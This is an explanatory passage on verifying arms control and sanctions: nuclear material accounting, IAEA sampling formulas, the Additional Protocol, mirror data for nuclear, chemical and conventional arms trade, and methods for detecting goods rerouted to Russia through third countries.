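Inspectors who keep a running total of yearly balances could catch a large, sustained diversion, but not one that supplied a small arsenal. Suppose someone at Rokkasho took 8 kg of plutonium a year and the yearly error was 32 kg. The running total would take 173 years to meet the standard of 95 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms. If the thief took 32 kg a year, detection to that standard would take 11 years, by which time about 350 kg would be missing.

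A growing total is also hard to interpret, because a badly calibrated scale produces the same pattern as theft. The IAEA guide describes a plant handling highly enriched uranium where the cumulative MUF rose for several years. The agency, the government and the operator traced much of the increase to uranium in waste that nobody had measured properly. That explanation was innocent, but an operator can also cheat by overstating how much uranium went out with the waste, which can bring the MUF back to zero. Inspectors therefore have to check the waste figures as well.

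### Choosing which items to measure

So far the thief has kept honest records and relied on measurement error to hide the loss. The thief could instead falsify the records, for example by emptying a can of plutonium and still listing it as full. The books would then balance perfectly, and inspectors could discover the theft only by measuring the can.

They rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose items at random. The IAEA calculates how many they need with this formula:

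**n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))**

Here N is the number of items in the store, d is the number that are missing or empty, β is the chance of finding none of them that the inspectors will accept, and n is the number they must check. If inspectors check n items, each of the d items has a 1 − n/N chance of going unchecked. The chance that all d go unchecked is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

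Inspectors do not know d, but they can work out the smallest value that matters. Suppose a store holds 200 cans of plutonium oxide powder, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty four cans to get 8 kg, so d is 4. If the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing all four, β is 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is 0.562, so n is 200 × 0.438, which rounds up to 88 cans. For an even chance of detection, they would need to check only 32.

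The state could instead take a tenth of the powder from each of 40 cans. Because far more cans would be faulty, inspectors would need to check only 12 for the same 90 per cent chance of selecting a faulty one. But detecting that a can is 10 per cent short takes a much better measurement than detecting that it is empty. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many items with precise measurements on a few.

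The formula assumes that inspectors will recognise any faulty item they pick, and that the state cannot predict their choice or refill the empty cans before the inspectors arrive. To stop a state from moving the same material between two plants, the IAEA sometimes inspects both at once. The formula works for any items that inspectors can identify individually, including AI chips.

### Material outside the books

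All these methods start from what a state has declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. Inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, and found the material where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building machines to enrich uranium for bombs, including large electromagnetic separators at Tarmiya. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. They learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers.

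Better measurements would not have exposed the separators, because the uranium in them had never entered the accounts. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel for a single bomb. Inspectors would have found the fuel missing at their next visit, but visits were months apart, so that might have been too late.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. It could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept a protocol must also tell the agency about things like uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit places on those sites to check that nothing is undeclared,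 and can go to other locations to resolve questions about the declarations or take environmental samples. They can wipe surfaces with clean cloths to collect particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which may reveal enrichment the state never reported.

The protocol does not let inspectors search a country at will. They may not check the additional declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and a state can restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets. Inspectors also could not request access for sampling across wide areas until the IAEA's board had approved the programme.

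The protocol also changes what the agency can conclude. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded in the early 2020s that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. For another 60, it was still checking for undeclared material and concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use. It reached the same limited conclusion for 45 countries that had inspection agreements but no protocol in force.

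Where the IAEA has reached the wider conclusion, it may inspect declared plants less intensively. It reasons that a state would need a secret plant to turn diverted material into a bomb. Kuperman and colleagues object that this relies on the agency finding every secret plant, and that a state could send the material abroad. According to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards had already conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that all undeclared activity would be found.

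Countries that already have nuclear weapons would present a further problem. They made large stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium with no inspectors present, so outsiders could not be sure of the opening figure in the accounts. Göttsche and Glaser's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* includes a proposal to reconstruct past production, which researchers call nuclear archaeology. The methods still need development.

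## Comparing what exporters and importers report

When goods cross a border, two governments may record the same transfer, one as an export and the other as an import. Inspectors can use these paired records, called mirror data, to check one state's records against the other's. If State A reports sending 300 drones to State B, and B reports receiving 200, either a report is false or the two governments counted differently.

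If the exporter's figure is higher, some of the goods may have gone elsewhere, or the importer may be hiding part of what it bought. If the importer's figure is higher, the exporter may have left out some sales. But most gaps have innocent causes, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, so the two countries counted it in different years. Inspectors have to account for these gaps before they can tell whether any suspicious ones remain.

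### Matching nuclear shipments

The IAEA's version of this comparison is called transit matching. When nuclear material leaves one material balance area for another, the authorities at each end send the agency an inventory change report. Each report gives the batch name, the quantity, and codes for the material and the facilities. The receiver should first report the quantity that the shipper declared, even if its own measurement differs, and send a correction later. Otherwise, small measurement differences would prevent many matches.

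*Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) gives the volume as about 900,000 transactions a year, including about 500,000 transfers. The IAEA first uses software to pair the reports, which it calls machine matching. The software could match about 95 per cent of domestic transfers but only 25 per cent of foreign ones. IAEA staff then try to match the rest by hand, and they regularly send governments lists of the transfers that remain unmatched. Some remain unmatched for years or even decades.

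The receiver of a foreign transfer often gives the batch a new name, so the low rate for these transfers does not mean that three-quarters of them are suspicious. Within one country, a single authority can make every plant use the same codes and check the reports before sending them. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015), in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*, suggested adding the container number, which states did not have to report.

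The receiver may also divide a shipment into several batches or combine several shipments into one (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019, *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*). If a plant ships 900 kg of uranium as one batch and the receiver records three batches of 300 kg, the totals agree, but no line in one report matches a line in the other.

Sometimes an exporter's report is correct when sent but later becomes wrong. At a workshop run by Gilligan and colleagues, officials discussed a hypothetical case in which a ship broke down and returned with its cargo after the government had reported the export. Mismatches can also arise because countries with nuclear weapons report many of their transfers voluntarily and can leave out details that other states must give, so one side may report a transfer that the other does not.

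Frazar and colleagues built a prototype of a shared digital ledger that would try to match each transfer as soon as a state entered it and score how closely the records matched. They acknowledged that ordinary software could do both. Better software would still depend on states' reports, and Gilligan and colleagues attributed the backlog more to inaccurate reports than to late ones.

Even a perfect match shows only that both sides are describing the same shipment, because the receiver starts by copying the shipper's figure and may not have weighed the material. Inspectors still need the later correction and their own measurements to find out whether any material went missing on the way.

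### Why most chemical declarations disagree

The OPCW compares the yearly trade totals that governments declare, not individual shipments. The declarations cover two groups of chemicals that have civilian uses but could also be used to make chemical weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Triethanolamine, for example, is an ingredient in cosmetics, but it is on Schedule 3 because chemists can turn it into a blister agent.

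For each chemical, a government adds up the year's trade with each partner. OPCW staff record a transfer discrepancy if the two governments' totals differ by more than a threshold. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, one tonne for most Schedule 2 chemicals, and 100 kg for the most toxic Schedule 2 chemicals, except the incapacitating agent BZ, for which it is 1 kg.

Governments declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023, 807 of them above the thresholds, according to the OPCW (2025). The exporter and importer disagreed about 567 of those 807, or 70 per cent. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports disagreement about 581 of 817 transfers for 2019, or 71 per cent. Member states had already called for more work on the problem in 2013.

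Exporters' and importers' records of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, agree almost perfectly. The OPCW found that both governments notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both to report each transfer 30 days in advance, so OPCW staff can compare two notices of the same planned shipment. The small number of transfers also helps. But the contrast suggests that the design of the reporting system affects the match rate at least as much as states' honesty does.

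OPCW staff reviewed the discrepancies for 2015 and found that most came from differences in how states applied the rules and collected data, according to the OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017). The table gives examples of how this happens, taken from the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* and *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022).

| Cause | Exporter declares | Importer declares | Result |
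|---|---|---|---|
| The exporter counts mixtures containing over 10% of the chemical, the importer only those over 30% | 25.8 tonnes | 21 tonnes | A gap of 4.8 tonnes |
| Both ignore companies that trade less than one tonne, and the exports came from several small sellers | 1.2 tonnes | 2.6 tonnes | A gap of 1.4 tonnes |
| One side declares a mixture, the other its two ingredients | 58 tonnes | 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes | Three discrepancies from one trade |
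| One side confuses units, or commas with decimal points | 60 tonnes | 60,000 tonnes | A gap of 59,940 tonnes |
| The shipment crosses the year-end | 60 tonnes in 2019 | 60 tonnes in 2020 | A gap in each year |

Officials also confuse chemicals with similar names, such as dimethyl phosphite and diethyl phosphite. Those who rely on customs data may be unable to distinguish chemicals that share a customs code. Some importers name the country that sent the invoice instead of the one that dispatched the goods. One mistake can produce two or three discrepancies, so the count of 567 probably overstates the number of disputed shipments.

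The thresholds can also hide trade. If a state secretly bought 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from each of four suppliers, it would have 100 tonnes, but none of the four gaps would be large enough to count as a discrepancy. Lower thresholds would close this loophole, but OPCW staff would have to deal with many more gaps that have innocent explanations.

Each year the staff send every state concerned a letter listing its discrepancies. The OPCW handbook sets out eight steps for the officials who receive it:

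1. Check the letter against the state's own declaration.
2. Compare it with earlier letters, to find year-end shipments and repeated errors.
3. Look for typing mistakes, omissions and double counting.
4. Compare the figures with customs and licensing records.
5. Ask the companies to check theirs.
6. Contact the other government.
7. If the gap remains, look for traders who have never declared anything.
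8. Report the result to the OPCW and correct the declaration if necessary.

The sixth step often causes trouble because some countries' confidentiality laws stop officials from sharing trade data. Those officials may still be able to give the other government a hint, such as the port and approximate date of arrival. A government that finds no error can select "not identified" on the reply form, which confirms its original figure. If both governments do this, the discrepancy remains, and the eight steps do not include an inspection to resolve it.

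An importing or exporting government that has not yet filed its declaration can look as if it is hiding the trade. The OPCW received 72 declarations for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, compared with 76 by the previous year's deadline. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 arrived on 30 March 2026, a year late.

### Conventional arms

The same comparison is harder for conventional weapons, because often only one side reports. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which dates from 1991, asks all member states for yearly reports on their imports and exports of major weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships, but reporting is voluntary (World Peace Foundation, *How big is the international arms trade?*, 2018).

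The UN disarmament office's *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022) describes the pairing of exports and imports as a "built-in verification mechanism" and estimates that the Register has captured over 90 per cent of the global arms trade. Coverage can be this high even if few importers report, because a handful of countries export most of the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* argues that the reporting systems would be almost worthless without the largest exporters. But if only the exporter reports, nobody can check its figure against the importer's.

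The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, requires its members to report every year. By late August 2026, 70 of the 115 states that owed a report for 2025 (61 per cent) had sent one, according to Nijs (2026) in *Status of Reporting*. Only 41 per cent were on time. States kept 30 per cent of the reports for 2025 from the public, up from 8 per cent for 2015.

These rates limit what outsiders can compare. For two of the 115 states picked at random, the chance that both reported is about 37 per cent, and the chance that both reports are public is about 18 per cent. Outsiders might be able to check a larger share of actual trade, since states that trade heavily may be more likely to report. However, the United States and Russia, two of the largest exporters, are not parties to the treaty.

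Even when both states report, their reports may not cover the same thing. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) notes that the treaty lets states report either the transfers they authorised or those that took place, and leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. If state A licenses the sale of 100 armoured vehicles to state B and delivers 40 that year, A can report 100 and B can report 40 without either breaking the rules. Reports can also cover different periods. In the first round, most states counted transfers up to the end of 2015, but Germany counted up to 14 April 2016 and Poland up to 10 August, according to BICC (2016), a German research centre.

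More detail can resolve some of these differences. In the late 1990s, the United States began naming the models of the weapons it exported. According to the Acronym Institute, this made clear why many of its figures differed from the importers'. If an exporter reports ten combat aircraft and the importer reports six, the model names might show that the other four are trainers, which the importer does not count.

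The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps its own record of arms deals, compiled from news reports, trade journals, company statements and official documents. It lists the supplier, the recipient, the type of weapon and the estimated number delivered. SIPRI can therefore find a transfer that neither government has reported, if it leaves some public trace. The record excludes most small arms, and it is not fully independent because SIPRI also uses governments' own reports.

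SIPRI's *Arms Watch* compared exporters' and importers' reports to the UN Register for 1992 and measured how far each type of weapon could be verified this way. It also used suppliers' reports to reconstruct Saudi Arabia's imports. Before comparing the Register with SIPRI's own list, it had to establish how many items on the list met the Register's definitions, since any that didn't would look like omissions from the Register.

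Later checks found similar problems. SIPRI judged the Ukrainian and Turkish reports for 2014 consistent with other sources, but found major flaws in many other reports, including those of several of the most important exporters and importers. The campaign group Control Arms (2018) noted mismatches between imports and exports in the Arms Trade Treaty reports for 2016. Unlike the OPCW, the Register has no annual procedure for sending out a list of discrepancies and asking both governments to explain them.

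### Working through a discrepancy

An analyst can save time by first testing the explanations that are most common and easiest to check. Suppose A has promised to deliver no more than 400 drones a year to B, and each drone counts toward the limit on the day it arrives. A reports exporting 420 drones to B in 2025, which looks like a violation, but B reports importing only 190, so the analyst has to explain a gap of 230.

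**Timing.** A ship carrying 60 drones left A in December 2025 and arrived in B in January 2026. Another 20 drones left in December 2024 and arrived in 2025, so B counted them in 2025 and A did not. To put B's 2025 figure on the same basis as A's, the analyst adds 60 and subtracts 20.

**Units.** B recorded 30 sets as 30 items. Each set contained five drones, so B's figure is 120 too low.

**Classification.** B's customs office listed 25 reconnaissance drones as surveying equipment.

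**Transit country.** B recorded 15 drones as imports from State C, where the ship had stopped on the way.

| Step | Correction | B's figure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | – | 190 | 230 |
| Timing | +60 − 20 | 230 | 190 |
| Units | +120 | 350 | 70 |
| Classification | +25 | 375 | 45 |
| Transit country | +15 | 390 | 30 |

The last 30 drones left A in March 2025, addressed to a company in B. Port records in C show that they arrived there, but neither B's customs office nor the company has any record of them. The analyst can now investigate a specific shipment, with a date, a place and perhaps 30 serial numbers. The drones may have been diverted to another country, or B's army may have collected them without telling customs.

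The corrections also change the conclusion about the cap. Of the 420 drones, 60 arrived in 2026, while 20 shipped in 2024 arrived in 2025. Deliveries in 2025 were therefore at most 380, even if the missing 30 reached B. A kept its promise to B, but if the 30 drones went to a country under embargo, someone violated that embargo.

Each correction needs evidence, because a government trying to hide a diversion can offer the same innocent explanations. If B says that 60 drones arrived in January, they should appear in its 2026 report, and their serial numbers should match A's shipping list. Discrepancies involving a transit country need particular care, because the importer may have written down the wrong country or a dealer may have used a third country to hide where the goods were going, as dealers did when sending goods to Russia through Central Asia after 2022. For AI chips, Nvidia's sales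 figures and customs records can differ because they count different things.

The analyst should check individual shipments even when the totals agree. If B had mistakenly counted 30 drones twice, the extra 30 would have offset the 30 that disappeared, and the totals would have matched.

### When neither side reports

Mirror data can reveal a hidden transfer only if at least one side reports it. If country A ships 100 drones to country B and neither reports them, their figures still agree. The OPCW's letters have the same limit, because the staff can list only trade that at least one government has declared.

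China supplied Iran with about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991, and neither government told the IAEA at the time. Iran acknowledged the import only in 2003. Two governments can both fail to report a transfer, whether or not they have agreed to hide it.

When a supplier and a buyer break an embargo, both have a reason not to report the trade, so mirror data are weakest where a violation is most likely to be deliberate. They work better when someone deceives one of the governments. For example, a dealer might get an export licence by naming B as the destination and then sell the drones elsewhere. A would record an export to B, but B would have no import to record.

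A count of stocks could still expose the two governments. A will have 100 fewer drones than its other records show, unless it falsifies those too, and B will have 100 extra drones to hide from inspectors. If inspectors cannot count either country's stocks, they need evidence that neither government controls, such as a port record in another country or a satellite image of the ship.

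## Finding goods sent through a third country

A supplier that wants to hide a delivery can send the goods to another country first, which is called third-country routing. Comparing the exporter's and importer's records may not reveal it. If a dealer in Kazakhstan imports machine tools from Germany and sells them to a Russian factory, Germany's figure for exports to Kazakhstan and Kazakhstan's figure for imports from Germany will match. Analysts therefore check whether Kazakhstan has started to import more machine tools than it is likely to use.

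Most of the recent evidence comes from trade with Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and others banned exports of many goods to Russia, from weapons parts to luxury clothing. By the end of that year, the EU's bans covered all or part of 2,182 of the roughly 5,400 product codes in the customs classification. China, Turkey and most of Russia's neighbours in Central Asia and the Caucasus did not join the bans.

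### How the goods change destination

In the simplest arrangement, a trading company in the third country buys the goods, imports them and re-exports them to the real customer. The manufacturer may not know about the re-export, because the company has named itself or a local factory as the end user. A factory that is named but never receives the goods is a false end user. Some trading companies work from free-trade zones, where goods can change owners and get new documents without formally entering the country, so the goods may not appear in the country's import figures.

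Other goods never reach the third country. A lorry bound for Kyrgyzstan can cross Russia on the way, and the driver can unload there. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia also belong to a customs union with Russia and Belarus. Customs officials do not inspect trade between members, according to bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*, so goods sent on from these three countries to Russia may leave little trace.

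### From the baseline to the excess

The analyst first works out a baseline, which is what the third country imported before the restrictions. An average over several years is safer than a single year, because one large order can distort a small country's figures. The excess is whatever the country now imports beyond the baseline, after allowing for growth that would have happened anyway:

**excess = actual imports − baseline × expected growth factor**

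If imports would have grown by 2 per cent without the restrictions, the growth factor is 1.02.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) studied the trade around Russia in *The Eurasian roundabout*, a paper for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD). They extended the work to the end of 2023 in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024). From March to December of 2022 and 2023, EU and British exports to Russia averaged 38 per cent of their average for the same months of 2017 to 2021, adjusted for inflation. By the same measure, exports to Kazakhstan were at 154 per cent, to Armenia at 213 per cent, to Kyrgyzstan at 573 per cent and to the world as a whole at 102 per cent.

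An excess is much harder to detect in a large trading centre. Suppose a small country imports $50 million of electronics a year and the figure normally varies by 10 per cent, or $5 million. If dealers route another $100 million through it, the increase will be obvious. But if a large trading centre imports $50 billion a year, the same 10 per cent variation is $5 billion, and an extra $100 million would not stand out. For this reason, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, do not try to attribute increases in exports to Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates to sanctions evasion.

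### Could the country use the goods?

A country may import more because it needs more, so the analyst next asks whether its economy could absorb the excess. Chupilkin and colleagues calculated that in 2022 the additional trade from Western economies equalled 8 to 11 per cent of GDP in Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. Including the extra goods from China and Turkey raised the figure for Kyrgyzstan to as much as 90 per cent. No country could suddenly consume additional imports worth nearly as much as its annual output.

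The test is more precise for a single product. For machine tools, an analyst can ask how many factories in the country use them, how many each could install and whether there are enough trained operators. The analysis is even simpler when a country with no aircraft manufacturer imports drone engines.

The same reasoning can expose a false country of origin. According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), China's recorded oil imports from Malaysia rose from about 0.2 million barrels a day in 2019 to 1.1 million in 2023, more than Malaysia produced. Much of Iran's oil reaches China after traders transfer it between ships and relabel it as Malaysian.

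### Goods that never arrived

Goods that disappear in transit leave a gap between the exporting country's records and the destination country's. Most innocent causes of such gaps already existed before 2022, so Chupilkin and colleagues looked for a sudden change in the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports.

For a typical product sent from the EU or Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan, recorded imports almost equalled recorded exports from 2017 to 2021. In 2022 the ratio of imports to exports dropped abruptly, and more than $2 billion of exported goods were missing from import records that year and again in 2023. For one group of engine parts, recorded imports fell from 95 per cent of recorded exports in 2021 to 17 per cent in 2022.

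The economists compared the three countries with the rest of the world to rule out a general decline in the quality of trade records. The ratio for the three nearly halved relative to that group. For other neutral countries bordering the customs union, it fell by less than 7 per cent. Lorries leaving the union have to pass a customs post, which may make it harder for a shipment to go missing. The economists also checked India, which trades heavily with both the EU and Russia but does not border the union, and found no significant change.

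Some of the missing goods were not under sanctions. The ratio fell by about 57 per cent for industrial goods on the EU's list and by about 38 per cent for goods not on it. Many Western companies had voluntarily stopped selling to Russia, so Russian buyers had a reason to obtain even legal goods indirectly.

The goods that disappeared made up about half of the additional exports to the three countries, according to *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2025), the latest version of the study. Disappearances were probably cheaper than genuine re-exports, since nobody had to carry the goods to Central Asia and back. In February 2023, the EU banned the transit through Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Over the rest of that year, losses of these goods declined relative to losses of other goods but did not stop.

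### A range for the diverted goods

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much EU and British trade was diverted. In March to December of 2022 and 2023, exports to the three countries averaged $5.3 billion above the baseline, an increase of 78 per cent. The baseline was therefore about $6.8 billion (5.3 ÷ 0.78), and actual exports were about $12.1 billion.

The result depends on how much these exports would have grown without the sanctions. If they had kept pace with EU and British exports to the whole world, they would have grown by 2 per cent. For a cautious estimate, an analyst could use the 48 per cent growth in exports to Uzbekistan, a neighbour outside the customs union. That figure probably overstates the growth in real demand, since some of the goods sent to Uzbekistan may also have gone on to Russia.

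| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $6.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Expected growth | 48% | 2% |
| Expected exports | $10.1 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Actual exports | $12.1 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Excess | $2.0 billion | $5.2 billion |

The goods that never arrived were worth more than $2 billion a year. This provides a separate check on the low estimate, because an estimate much below that amount would be hard to defend.

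The high estimate depends on what happened to the remaining $3 billion or so of goods, which did arrive. The three countries' recorded exports to Russia rose by $4.2 billion over the same months, more than enough to account for them. But some of those exports must have been Chinese or Turkish goods, because China and Turkey had increased their own sales to the three countries by $12.8 billion. The trade figures don't show how much, so the range stays at roughly $2 billion to $5 billion.

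Not all of this trade broke the sanctions. Only about $4.1 billion of the $5.3 billion increase was in product codes that the EU restricted, and some restrictions applied to only part of a code. Both amounts are small compared with the $65 billion fall in direct exports to Russia. *The Eurasian Roundabout* estimates that these routes offset less than 10 per cent of the sanctions' impact overall, but more than half for many individual products.

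### Other explanations for the increase

If Kazakhstan's economy is booming, its imports of most goods should rise, whether or not Russia can buy them directly. Chupilkin and colleagues used a method called triple differencing to separate this growth in demand from the rerouting of goods to Russia. They compared exports before and after the sanctions, to the three countries and to the rest of the world, and of goods on and off the sanctions list.

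Suppose exports of listed goods to Kazakhstan double while exports of unlisted goods rise by half. Exports of listed goods have risen by a third relative to unlisted goods, since 2 ÷ 1.5 is about 1.33. If exports of both groups to the rest of the world grew at the same rate, that relative increase of a third is the estimated effect of the sanctions.

In the real data, the extra rise was between 25 and 45 per cent, depending on the type of goods. It began within months of the sanctions, with no such difference before them. The result for dual-use goods was less certain. When the economists used a method that also counted months with no trade, the extra rise was only about 5 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

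**Relocated companies.** A software firm that moves from Moscow to Yerevan will buy its computers in Armenia instead of Russia. Triple differencing does not exclude this shift, because computers may be on the sanctions list and the firm's demand has moved. But the firm's computers should arrive in Armenia and stay there, so relocation cannot explain goods that disappear in transit or a rise in Armenian exports of the same goods to Russia. An investigator can also check whether the firm has staff and an office that would need the equipment.

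**Price changes.** Trade figures usually give values, so a price rise can look like a rise in quantity. Price rises explain little of the growth in Western exports to the three countries, because the average value per unit rose by only about 3 per cent. They matter more for goods entering Russia. Prices of Chinese exports to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sent elsewhere, according to a Bank of Finland study reported in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. A Russian company that spent the same amount in both years would have received 47 per cent fewer goods in 2024.

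High prices don't prove that goods came through a third country. CEPII's *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025) attributes the rise in Russian import prices mainly to exporters taking larger profits from customers with few alternatives.

**Reclassification.** An exporter might declare a restricted product under the code for a similar, unrestricted one. For example, the EU restricts industrial X-ray machines but not dental ones. Chupilkin and colleagues examined more than 1,300 unrestricted codes similar to restricted ones. Exports under these codes to the three countries became slightly more common, but the rise in their value was not statistically significant. The economists concluded that false product codes were not important overall, though they may have mattered for particular goods.

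### Battlefield electronics and their origins

The sanctioning governments gave special attention to 50 "common high-priority items", which are types of product that Russia needs for its weapons, including computer chips, navigation equipment and machine tools. Far more of these items pass through China and Hong Kong than through Central Asia, so analysts have needed other methods to tell whether goods are Western products sent indirectly or Chinese substitutes.

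*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually good source, Russian customs records, to study a wider group of sanctioned products. For each transaction, the records list both the country that shipped the goods and the country that made them. This makes it possible to distinguish rerouted goods, such as a German machine sent from Turkey, from substitutes, such as a Turkish machine sent from Turkey. The comparison group consisted mainly of products and countries that the sanctions did not affect.

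Direct imports of goods that the supplying country had banned fell by 55 per cent relative to that group. Imports of sanctioned products from ten countries on relatively good terms with Russia, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, more than doubled. Almost all of this increase was rerouted trade, and about two-thirds of it came from countries that had imposed sanctions. The true share may have been higher, because Russian importers had good reason to hide that goods came from the West. Rerouting replaced only about half of the lost imports, and total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27 per cent.

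This offset is much larger than the 10 per cent in the EBRD study, but the two results do not conflict. The EBRD figure covers routes through three small economies and goods lost on the way to them, while the customs records also cover China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) is harder to reconcile with these findings. Ito used yearly figures up to 2024 to check whether countries that bought more of a product from the EU also sold more of it to Russia. Ito found "nuanced but limited" evidence of rerouting and gave more weight to sales by other suppliers such as China, India and Turkey. But yearly totals do not identify who made the goods, and EU exports to China are so large that a small rerouted share would hardly affect them. Because the test depends on onward exports, it also misses goods that never reach the third country. For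 2022 and 2023, the customs records are the stronger evidence.

Russian trade records have become less useful. Russia has stopped publishing detailed trade figures, and the transaction records that researchers obtain unofficially have been incomplete since 2023, according to the April edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* from the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026). Analysts now have to rely on what other countries report sending to Russia, which Risinger and colleagues acknowledge undercounts the trade.

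The change of source may help explain why two estimates from the same institute differ so much. The KSE Institute (2024) valued Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion for the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent below the level before the sanctions. The 2026 trackers found that imports of high-priority items had fallen by more than half for an extended period.

### Who owns the intermediary

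Trade statistics can show that goods are passing through a third country to a banned one, but not which firms are responsible. Investigators look for those firms in company registers, which may list a firm's directors, shareholders, address and date of registration. They look for firms that were registered soon after the restrictions began, deal in goods unrelated to their previous business, or share a director or address with a company in the banned country. A new company may be honest, so investigators also need records of what it bought and sold.

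Commercial databases can supply shipping records. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* draws on more than 295,000 such records from May 2022 to December 2023. The records name Chinese exporters and Russian importers, and cover only the most sensitive items on the list of high priority battlefield items.

Ownership records may reveal nothing if the real owners use relatives or friends as stand-ins. The United States had sanctioned a Kyrgyz company, Interstyle Plus, and its Russian partner, Alliance, for their part in obtaining Czech machine tools. Journalists found that the founders of the two companies had competed on the same fishing team, according to The Insider's *EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan*. This makes it harder for the founders to claim they met through an ordinary sale, though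 it does not prove smuggling.

The Insider also traced $1.3 million of Western automation equipment that a Latvian-registered company exported to Russia in 2024. According to documents, the shipments went through Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to two linked buyers, which sold the equipment to Russian factories. The investigators could name the exporter, the route and the customers, which would be impossible with an estimate based on national totals.

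Banks can sometimes stop such sales before the goods leave. When a buyer uses a letter of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment, the buyer's and seller's banks both have to check their customers. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the extra rise in exports of sanctioned goods to Russia's three neighbours was less than half as large for products that traders usually finance with letters of credit.

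Closing a company may achieve little, because its owners can register another. Kyrgyzstan ordered 50 businesses to stop operating in May 2026 and began liquidating another 19 in August, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Sanctions*. Reuters' *Iran's hidden web of military agencies* (2026) reports that Iran's procurement network has more than 5,000 companies and other entities.

### How the routes moved

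Enforcement can reduce shipments through a third country within weeks. In 2023, India typically sold Russia $1 million to $10 million of one group of high-priority electronics each month. Risinger and colleagues show that the figure reached $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they could face sanctions for handling payments for such sales, and in September sales fell to $7 million. Malaysia's exports of high-priority items to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025.

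Some of this trade may have moved to countries that publish less trade data. Thailand reported its highest monthly exports of these items to Russia, $32 million, in February 2025, and had released no later figures by April 2026. Kazakhstan's figures stopped in February 2024, and the United Arab Emirates publishes no detailed figures at all. Treating these gaps as zeros would make enforcement look more effective than it was.

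Exports of EU military goods to Russia declined more clearly. Until January 2024, indirect exports were between 13 and 24 per cent of the pre-war average, according to Eunews. Turkey handled 36 per cent of this trade, China 23 per cent, Hong Kong 16 per cent and the United Arab Emirates 10 per cent. *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries then reduced exports to 8 per cent of the pre-war level.

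China's share of Russia's high-priority imports rose from between 25 and 30 per cent before the war to between 75 and 85 per cent, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much for these goods as China's other customers did, although they warn that such comparisons depend heavily on the method. Some of the goods Russia imports are still made in the West. Between January 2024 and February 2025, it imported $9.4 million of Czech-made and $2.7 million of German-made high-priority goods through Hong Kong, according to The Brussels Times' *While Russia creates a humanitarian catastrophe in Kyiv*.

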